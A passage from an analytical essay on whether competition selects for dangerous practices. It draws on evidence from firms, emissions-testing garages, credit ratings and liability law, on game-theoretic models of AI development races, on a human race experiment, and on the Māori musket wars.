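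Domestic politics can also lead states to build dangerous weapons. Armed services compete for budgets, laboratories want to continue their research, and politicians want factories in their districts. All of them can benefit from a weapon that does nothing for the country's security. In the 1990s the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that domestic interests and the desire for prestige, as well as foreign threats, can lead governments to seek nuclear weapons. In Milner and Solstad's study, domestic lobbies mostly held technology back. But a weapons programme creates its own lobby, which may keep the programme going after the original threat has gone.

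The domestic and international explanations can also both apply. A laboratory may promote a new weapon for the sake of its budget, and a foreign government that sees only the finished weapon may then copy it out of fear. Competition between states would have spread the weapon, even though selection among states played no part in the laboratory's decision.

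## Are firms selected for risks that others bear?

Companies disappear much more often than states, few of which have disappeared since 1945. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 nations, which last roughly 250 years, and about 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. At those rates, fewer than one nation ends in a typical year, compared with at least 15 million companies. Waring and colleagues therefore expect companies to adapt much faster than nations, but to lack the habits that help a nation look after its territory, such as keeping oil reserves, supporting farmers and limiting pollution.

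These figures show only that selection among companies has many opportunities to act. When a restaurant closes because its owner retires, its kitchen habits may disappear regardless of their merits. Most of the 300 million companies are tiny, and very few could build a technology that endangers everyone.

Waring and colleagues found a correlation between companies' revenue and their carbon emissions, but this doesn't settle the question either. They compared emissions in 2019 with revenue in 2015, so they could not tell whether heavy emitters went on to grow. They also left out emissions from supply chains, so a company that buys its steel looks cleaner than one that makes it. A better test would compare companies of similar size in the same industry to see whether those with higher emissions per unit of revenue later gained market share.

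### Routines and profits

Selection can act on a practice only if it persists, preferably for longer than the people who perform it. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm on this idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms mostly follow routines, such as established ways of setting prices, hiring staff or checking products. Employees learn these routines on the job, and often nobody could write them all down. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory and looks for new ones when they are not, sometimes by copying a competitor. Profitable firms have more money to invest, so they grow, and a larger share of the industry comes to follow their routines, even if no unprofitable firm goes bankrupt.

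Garages that test vehicle emissions seem to have routines of this kind. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage, so leniency appears to depend more on the garage than on the inspector.

Profit can also reward a routine that nobody understands. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might think them wise. In another of his examples, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a firm that has led its industry for a decade may have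 no better routines than its rivals.

Alchian used the same reasoning to explain how an industry can change even when none of its managers change what they do. Suppose wages rise and no firm alters the size of its workforce. Firms that already needed few workers now have a cost advantage and gain market share, so the industry as a whole uses less labour. An industry could likewise become less careful without any manager deciding to take less care. Alchian also noticed that managers copy one another partly to avoid blame, because a manager who fails after breaking with custom looks reckless. If haste became customary, managers would have to justify being cautious.

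### How strongly do markets select?

Economists have mostly measured selection for productivity, which is easier to observe than care. An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because its better firms expand at the expense of the others. Let *sᵢ* be firm *i*'s share of the industry's workers and *πᵢ* its output per worker, and let a bar mark the average of two successive years. The change in the industry's productivity is then

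Σ *s̄ᵢ* Δ*πᵢ* + Σ Δ*sᵢ* *π̄ᵢ*.

The first sum measures improvement inside firms, which economists usually call learning, and the second measures selection. For example, suppose two firms each employ half the workers. One raises its output per worker from 120 to 126 and its share of workers to 52 per cent, while the other raises its output per worker from 80 to 82. The industry's productivity rises by 4.88. Learning contributes 4.04 of that rise and selection contributes 0.84, or about 17 per cent of it.

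In practice, selection usually contributes less. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied this method to about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, selection contributed 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in the United Kingdom. In Germany the figure was −1 per cent, because workers moved slightly towards less productive firms.

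Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether productive firms increased their sales faster. In the median industry of each country, productivity accounted for between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth. Nearly all of this came from recent changes in productivity, so firms tended to grow when they became more productive but gained almost nothing from already being productive. Selection was no stronger in the United States and the United Kingdom than in the more heavily regulated economies of France and Germany, though it was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. An earlier study of French and Italian firms, *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), found an even weaker link between productivity and growth.

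*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed newly founded American firms and found that the more productive ones were more likely to survive. Relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, which fits poorly with Alchian's theory. Neither result measures elimination, since the study could not distinguish firms that had closed from firms that were missing from the data. Productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of the variation in apparent closures. Selection was stronger in services, low-technology industries and industries with many competitors, so it may be weaker where a few firms develop an advanced technology. Selection may also be weakening over time, since Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues reported in 2020 that the growth of American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity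 since the 1980s.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that markets quickly eliminate all but the best firms. They are weaker evidence against the spread of dangerous practices, because "learning" in these studies includes anything a firm copies from its rivals. But if markets select this weakly for productivity, which affects a firm's costs every day, a small saving on safety is unlikely to decide which firms survive. The saving would have to be large, or the careless firm would have to offer something that customers wanted.

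### Garages that pass dirty cars

Motorists want lenient emissions tests. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Motorists whose car fails are 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to the garage than the test fee. The extra pollution from a wrongly passed car affects everyone nearby.

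Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Among similar cars in similar areas, each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional garage meant a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Several comparisons suggest that competition made garages more lenient. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own police force, university or company, so they have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more competitors nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars whose tests are easier to fake. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but some of its self-checks then show as incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. Faking a pass was easier for cars from 1996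 to 2000 because the rules allowed them two incomplete checks, compared with one for newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

Each nearby rival increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But with no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones, and they became equally lenient only when they had four or five rivals. These results therefore don't show that newcomers are simply less honest.

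About a fifth of the garages stopped testing during the four years, enough that selection could have had an effect. But Bennett and colleagues did not report whether strict garages closed sooner than lenient ones. Mechanics also erase fault codes knowingly, so the pattern fits a deliberate response to incentives at least as well as blind selection. In either case, the penalties were too weak to stop the cheating. The state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stricter limits may not help much if garages can cheat. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its standards, more than half the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

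Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating on emissions where carmakers faced fiercer competition. But firms can also do harm by agreeing not to compete. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left customers more boot space, but the cars polluted more.

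### Credit ratings and mortgages

Credit ratings create a similar conflict of interest. A rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors need an accurate rating, but the borrower usually pays for it and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Between 1997 and 2007, a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth to about a third, and it grew faster in some industries than in others.

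Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch's share of an industry grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn think that a reputation for accuracy became less worth protecting because competition lowered the future profits an agency could expect from it. Errors are also slow to emerge, since many bonds run for ten or twenty years.

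In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the result. They argued that hidden differences between industries could affect both ratings and Fitch's market share, and found no link between the two once they allowed for these differences. Evidence on the ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

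The evidence on mortgages differs between versions of the same study. One version, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009), examined more than 50 million applications in 387 American urban areas between 2000 and 2006, focusing on subprime lenders, which specialise in riskier borrowers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of competing lenders was associated with a fall of 3 percentage points in the share of subprime applications refused. There was no such relationship among ordinary lenders. Established subprime lenders also refused fewer applications as newcomers gained market share, perhaps because the newcomers could borrow more cheaply.

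In the version published in a journal, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) instead emphasise growing demand for loans, and their abstract does not mention competition. A fall in refusals is also an imperfect sign of carelessness, because the applicants may have changed in ways the data do not record. In a 2008 version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues had found that standards fell further where lenders sold more of their loans to investors, as we would expect if lenders worry less about a default when somebody else will bear the loss.

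The garage study is the most convincing of the three, because it includes garages that had neighbours but no customers to lose. None of the studies shows that careful firms disappeared because they were careful.

### When competition rewards trust and quality

Competition can also favour better behaviour. In 2018 the economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele reported that it makes people more trusting. Trust was higher among people whose firms faced more competition, and it rose among people who moved to more competitive industries and in American states where competition increased. It also rose in a laboratory experiment when the economists placed participants in groups that faced stiffer competition. They explain these results by cultural group selection, in which firms whose employees cooperate do better than those whose employees do not.

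This is a serious counterexample to the idea that competition generally corrupts people, but cooperation within a firm protects outsiders less than it may seem to. Cooperation helps a firm do whatever it is trying to do, and mechanics who trust one another may find it easier to pass dirty cars. The effect on outsiders depends on whether the firm's customers want the same thing as the outsiders.

Becker and Milbourn cite two cases where competition improved the quality of information. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative after Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been a monopoly. Competition also seems to have improved stock analysts' work. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and they make short-term predictions, so their errors soon become obvious. Bond-rating agencies, by contrast, are paid by the firms they rate,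 and their errors can stay hidden for years.

### When does harm count against the firm?

Customers can punish a firm for a danger if they notice it and know who caused it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Regulators grounded the airline the following month, passengers stayed away after it resumed flying, and in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline and dropped its name. Insurers can act before an accident if they have seen enough similar ones. After a series of boiler explosions in the United States, a company founded in Hartford in 1866 began insuring steam boilers and inspecting those it insured, which gave factory owners a financial reason to maintain them.

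Courts usually act after a firm has profited from the risk. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people with diseases that can take decades to appear. By then it had profited from asbestos for generations, and nobody could recover those profits from earlier shareholders and managers.

A simple calculation shows what liability needs in order to work. Suppose a precaution costs a firm *k* a year, and leaving it out adds a yearly probability *p* of an accident that does harm *H*. The firm has assets worth *A* and cannot pay more than that. Victims can prove their case with probability *q*, they receive their money *t* years later, and the firm discounts future costs at a yearly rate *r*. On average, care is cheaper for the firm only if

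*k* < *pq* min(*H*, *A*) / (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 million dollars a year, and going without it adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing 500 million dollars' worth of harm. The expected harm is 5 million a year, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. A firm with assets of 200 million can lose no more than those assets, so its expected loss is 2 million a year, which still makes the precaution worthwhile for the firm. If victims can prove only half of such cases, the expected loss falls to 1 million, and the firm gains nothing by taking the precaution. If victims also have to wait ten years for payment and the firm discounts at 7 per cent, the expected loss is about half a million. A firm with assets of 50 million has an expected loss of half a million even if it always has to pay at once.

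So harm counts against a firm when people can see it, trace it to the firm and obtain payment promptly, and the firm can afford to pay. Even then, as with the ten actors, a careless firm will look better than a careful one in most years, unless an insurer has already charged it for the risk.

Liability can even select for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. If two firms do the same dangerous work, the one with fewer assets has less to lose, so its expected costs are lower. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small companies in the United States by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

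Very large firms have a different advantage in that they can survive penalties that would destroy smaller ones. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment* recounts how researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road instead and found that some cars far exceeded American limits. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros, but the company sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, the year after the scandal broke.

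No firm could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, and courts might not survive to order payment. Liability can still discourage smaller accidents with similar causes, but the risk of the worst outcomes would have to affect a firm's costs in advance, for example through compulsory insurance. That works only if somebody is willing to insure the risk. American insurers would not cover the worst accident a nuclear reactor might cause, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability to get companies to build reactors anyway.

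## What do models and experiments on technology races show?

In a race to develop a powerful technology, the first to finish may take most of the gains, so saving a few weeks on testing could decide who wins. A small saving on safety seldom decides who survives among garages or rating agencies, because they compete for shares of a market. Most mathematical models of technology races describe rational arms races, in which rivals calculate their best move. Only a few include cultural selection, by having rivals copy those who succeed.

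### The number, hostility and knowledge of rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

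A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 1, a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win but also makes a win more likely to end badly. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams in the Nash equilibrium chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is higher. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more hostility, and rises when skill matters more than haste. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

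| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. When they know everyone's, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the race is dangerous when the second team is close behind, even if both teams are very capable.

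However, extra competitors can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added some to a race between two states. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

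1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 6. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, since cutting corners then buys a larger chance of victory.

Luck also changes how knowing a rival's capability affects safety. States that learn they are close cut their precautions, while states that learn they are far apart have less reason to. In the main comparison by Emery-Xu and colleagues, knowing the rival's capability made the race safer than secrecy did when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Their historical illustrations are less convincing. The United States built missiles hurriedly in the late 1950s because it believed Soviet boasts, and discovered in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental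 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This example shows that a mistaken belief can speed up a race, but not that the Americans neglected safety.

The danger grows if the loser's work can also cause a disaster. Suppose two states are as hostile as the model allows, neither knows its own capability, and their precautions matter equally. Each may take only half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered, because it bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only half the risk.

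### When is a lead safer than a close race?

A leader that can wait might use its lead to learn more about the technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

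If the state that is behind is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. But a very hostile state that is not far behind will gamble by cutting corners, because that is its only chance of winning, and the race becomes safer if it draws level. So keeping a rival behind could reduce the danger or increase it, depending on how hostile and capable the rival is.

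Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, when the most powerful available version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting that chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, though larger cuts eventually reduce it. The example assumes that states settle on the safest available equilibrium, which real rivals may fail to do.

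A leader may also be able to persuade a rival to hold back by offering something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the trailing state gives up one kind of technology. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without an outside enforcer, but when the prize is large, it works only for leads of certain sizes.

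### Racing for something not worth winning

Rational firms may race to build a technology even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the technology is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative.

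In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and that whoever wins, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, while every other firm's is −20. A firm that is sure somebody will build the technology would therefore rather build it first.

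This means self-interest can explain more cases. In the first example, with five firms, each firm that raced added to the total harm, so a selfish firm stayed out whenever the harm it would add exceeded its gain. When all the racers are trying to do the same thing first, a firm that withdraws mostly lets a rival cause the harm instead. A selfish firm may then decide based on the gain alone, as a blind imitator would.

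However, a firm in this example that had no rivals would lose 12 units by going ahead, so it would stay out. If every firm trusted the others to abstain, none would have a reason to start. The full model is more complicated, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution may lead its competitors to slow down. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner. With few firms, some of the money also goes into making it safer, but when the number of firms is above the critical number, the extra money makes a catastrophe more likely.

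In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Under the usual theory of investment, it is better to wait when the future is very uncertain, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. But a disaster that would destroy both countries, whichever caused it, doesn't affect either country's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so, because the loss is the same either way. The shared loss cancelled out in much the same way for the ten imitators, although they made no such comparison.

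Theorists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025) analysed a contest in which every player settles on the same level of dangerous activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. In this model, two players are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the contest less reckless. The case for merging rival developers therefore depends on details of the race that nobody has measured.

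### Racers who copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced calculation with imitation. In their model, 100 racers meet in pairs, and each follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe at first and then whatever the opponent did last. Safe work costs a fee and is slower. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast, but a racer who never takes precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains from the race. Racers then compare results. One with payoff *f*₁ copies another with payoff *f*₂ with probability

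1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))),

where *β* is the strength of selection. If *β* is zero, success has no influence and the racer might as well toss a coin.

In one simple case, racers compete in a short race for a prize so large that other payoffs can be ignored, and half the population is careful and half careless. A careful racer splits the prize with a careful opponent and loses to a careless one, so it averages a quarter of a prize. A careless racer takes the whole prize from a careful opponent and splits it with a careless one, so it averages three quarters. Because it finishes sooner, it also collects *s* times as much in the same period, but it loses its winnings with probability *p*. Caution therefore tends to spread only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), even though the racers as a group do better with caution once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*.

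If carelessness makes work 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 78 and 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, caution spreads without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness spreads and leaves the racers worse off, so enforcing caution would help them. Below 33 per cent, carelessness spreads and raises their average payoff, and Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do more harm than good. With five racers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless racer, who then wins.

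In the model, faster progress justifies a surprisingly high one-in-three chance of disaster because only the racers' payoffs count, and a racer can lose no more than its winnings. If each setback also did ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the racer, caution would be better for society once *p* exceeded 3 per cent, but the racers would still copy careless winners up to 78 per cent. Selection would therefore do harm over a much wider range, and the case against regulation would almost disappear.

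Han and colleagues tested a version of their model in which a careless racer's disaster also wipes out its careful opponent's payoff. This made almost no difference in short races, but a careful racer seldom wins anything against a careless one in those races, so it has almost nothing to lose. The result is weak evidence about catastrophes in which bystanders could lose far more than the prize.

In long races, regular income matters more than the final prize, and caution often spreads by itself. It can even spread further than is best for the racers as a group. In the model's standard case, a round's market is worth 4 and safe work costs 1. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe work and deny the offender that round's income, racers who are always safe have the advantage over careless ones at any level of *p*, although the group would earn more from carelessness whenever *p* was below a third.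 Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases, but their advice again leaves out the effects on outsiders. Carelessness spread more widely in long races when careful racers also suffered from their opponents' disasters, because caution then gave them less of an advantage.

### An experiment with human racers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this type. They recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

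Unsafe play always earned 1.4 points more in that round than safe play, but the big reward was a prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever had gone furthest. Losers faced no risk of a setback, but a winner who had played unsafe could suffer one and lose everything earned in the race. If all the winner's choices had been unsafe, the probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and it fell in proportion to the share of choices that had been safe.

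Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Racing therefore left both players worse off only in the two riskier groups.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. After the first round, people in both groups chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

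The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Its members played unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. But they took part months after most of the others, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

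In exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. One regression found that this more than doubled the odds of an unsafe choice (the chance of an unsafe choice divided by the chance of a safe one). A second regression, which the researchers had planned in advance, allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. In that regression, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

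The evidence about falling behind is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the one further behind was more likely to turn to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each person's first choice. Among people who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to do it again. Every participant also had a rival, so without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

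Players in the experiment endangered their own winnings to get ahead, but they put no one else's at risk. This is the experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about collectively dangerous technology. If others shared the loss, players might be more reckless, or they might be more careful because they did not want to hurt anyone. A version in which one player's setback wiped out everyone's earnings would represent collective danger much better.

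Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results, with four strategies and the same copying rule as before. In the model, the best strategy changes from constant unsafe play at low risk to a cautious form of tit for tat at high risk. But the best fit required a selection strength of only 0.01 and frequent random changes of strategy. At that strength, someone who sees a rival earn 50 points more, half the value of the prize, copies the rival 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model matches the groups' typical behaviour mainly by assuming a lot of noise. The participants also ran only one race each and never saw how other pairs had done. They could not copy the most successful strategy, so the experiment provides evidence about how people respond to an opponent but hardly any about cultural selection.

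### How much depends on the assumptions

| | Who suffers from a disaster | What winning is worth | How racers choose | What caution costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams equally | More to hostile teams | They calculate | A lower score |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | All states equally | More to hostile states | They calculate | A lower chance of winning |
| Stafford and colleagues | Both states equally | More to hostile states | They calculate | Waiting, or a weaker version |
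| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone, including firms that stay out | A very large prize for being first | They calculate | Resources for speed |
| Han and colleagues | The careless racer, and in one version its opponent | Nearly everything in short races, little in long ones | They copy success | A fee and slower work |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The careless winner only | 100 points, against at most 2.4 a round | People decide for themselves | Half a step and 1.4 points a round |

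The models in which a disaster hurts everyone don't include imitation, and in the model that does, racers can lose only what they stood to win. None of these models combines imitation with a shared loss much larger than the prize, as the example of the ten actors did. Each part of that example therefore has some support, but there is no direct test of the parts together.

The size of the prize has a more consistent effect. A larger advantage from being first, or more hostility towards rivals who might get there first, generally leads to more risk. Han and colleagues' results for long races suggest that caution is more likely to succeed when a technology brings in steady income and nobody expects a final victory. Rivals who merely believe that a decisive prize is near may behave as if it were, and they cannot use a model to find out whether they are right.

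All six also assume that caution slows racers down or costs them money. The size of the slowdown may matter less than how reliably the faster racer wins. In the short races of Han and colleagues, carelessness that speeds up work by only 1 per cent still spreads and leaves the racers collectively worse off whenever *p* is between 1 and 67 per cent, because the faster racer always takes the whole prize. If luck played as large a part as Emery-Xu and colleagues allow, such a small advantage would hardly change who won. If careful testing found faults early enough to prevent longer delays, the careful racer might finish first, and others would copy its caution.

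## Which competitions undermined those who took part?

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had only a few pounds at stake. Real races have had much higher stakes, but a historical case shows that competition ruined the competitors only if it meets three conditions. The practice must have given its users an advantage over rivals, it must have spread because those rivals disappeared or copied it, and the competitors as a whole must have ended up worse off than if all of them had held back.

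The last requirement is the hardest to establish, because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People who fought with a new weapon might have fought almost as destructively without it. The answer also depends on who counts as a competitor. A king can gain from a war that ruins his subjects, and mortgage brokers before 2008 could keep their commissions when borrowers and banks lost money.

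### Muskets in New Zealand

In the early nineteenth century, Māori lived in tribes with no ruler above them, and European traders began to sell them muskets. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, the northern tribe Ngāpuhi was the first to use muskets in battle, around 1807, but warriors from Ngāti Whātua overwhelmed them with traditional weapons. The guns were slow to reload and unreliable beyond about 50 metres.

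After their defeat, Ngāpuhi bought more guns rather than copying the winners, who had used clubs. Their leader Hongi Hika, who had lost two brothers in the battle, and his wife and adviser Turikātuku believed that enough muskets would make the tribe unbeatable, according to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*. Hongi encouraged missionaries to settle nearby because they would bring trade. So when the arms race began, Ngāpuhi's leaders foresaw at least the advantage that muskets could give them.

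Ngāpuhi were also lucky to live around the Bay of Islands, the most popular port for European ships, which gave them a near monopoly on guns (Hepburn-Roper, 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*). From 1818 their war parties raided across the North Island. British visitors estimated that Ngāpuhi had 500 muskets in 1820, and Hongi acquired 300 more in 1821. His opponents retreated into fortified villages, called pā, but still lost.

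Around 1820 a single musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, and prices were highest during the great northern raids, when demand peaked. Buyers then needed a steady supply of powder and lead. Most of the muskets were badly made, and Bentley (1997) argues in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* that traders preferred to sell poor ones because warriors would soon need replacements. Ngāpuhi put captives to work producing goods to trade for muskets, which helped them take more captives. The artist Augustus Earle, who visited in 1827, wrote that people grew potatoes, reared pigs and prepared flax "not for their own use or comfort", but to buy firearms, according to Scoop's *Sale of muskets a hit at Kerikeri Mission*.

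Other tribes had to arm themselves or move away, and some did both. Te Rauparaha led the Ngāti Toa tribe south to the Kapiti region partly because muskets were easier to buy there, according to Te Papa's *War, migration, and change*. Ngāpuhi had lost their dominance by 1825, and large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828. But tribes kept buying muskets. Hepburn-Roper found in shipping records that Sydney exported more than 18,000 to New Zealand during the 1830s, or about one for every four or five Māori alive in 1840, though some must have replaced broken guns.

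The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, far to the east, had a long-standing law against killing. It kept the peace as long as everyone who could reach the islands obeyed it. In 1835 two tribes displaced by the wars, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded with guns. The Moriori debated whether to fight and decided to keep their law. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved most of the rest.

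### How much harm did the muskets do?

Bentley puts the deaths in the wars at about 20,000. In Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*, the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai estimate that 120,000 Māori died of all causes between 1810 and 1840, and that perhaps 700 deaths a year, or 21,000 in all, resulted directly or indirectly from war. They think disease mattered more. Some estimates of the war deaths are as high as 40,000. Many of the original reports came from the victors, who wanted to look formidable, or from missionaries, who wanted Britain to intervene.

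The size of the population is also uncertain. Pool and Kukutai accept a figure of 100,000 for 1769, which they attribute to the explorer James Cook. Victoria University of Wellington's *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population* (2019) traces the figure to a guess that the naturalist Johann Forster published in 1778, and argues that none of the usual evidence for it is sound. A toll of 700 deaths a year would be 0.7 per cent of a population of 100,000, but less than 0.5 per cent of a population of 150,000.

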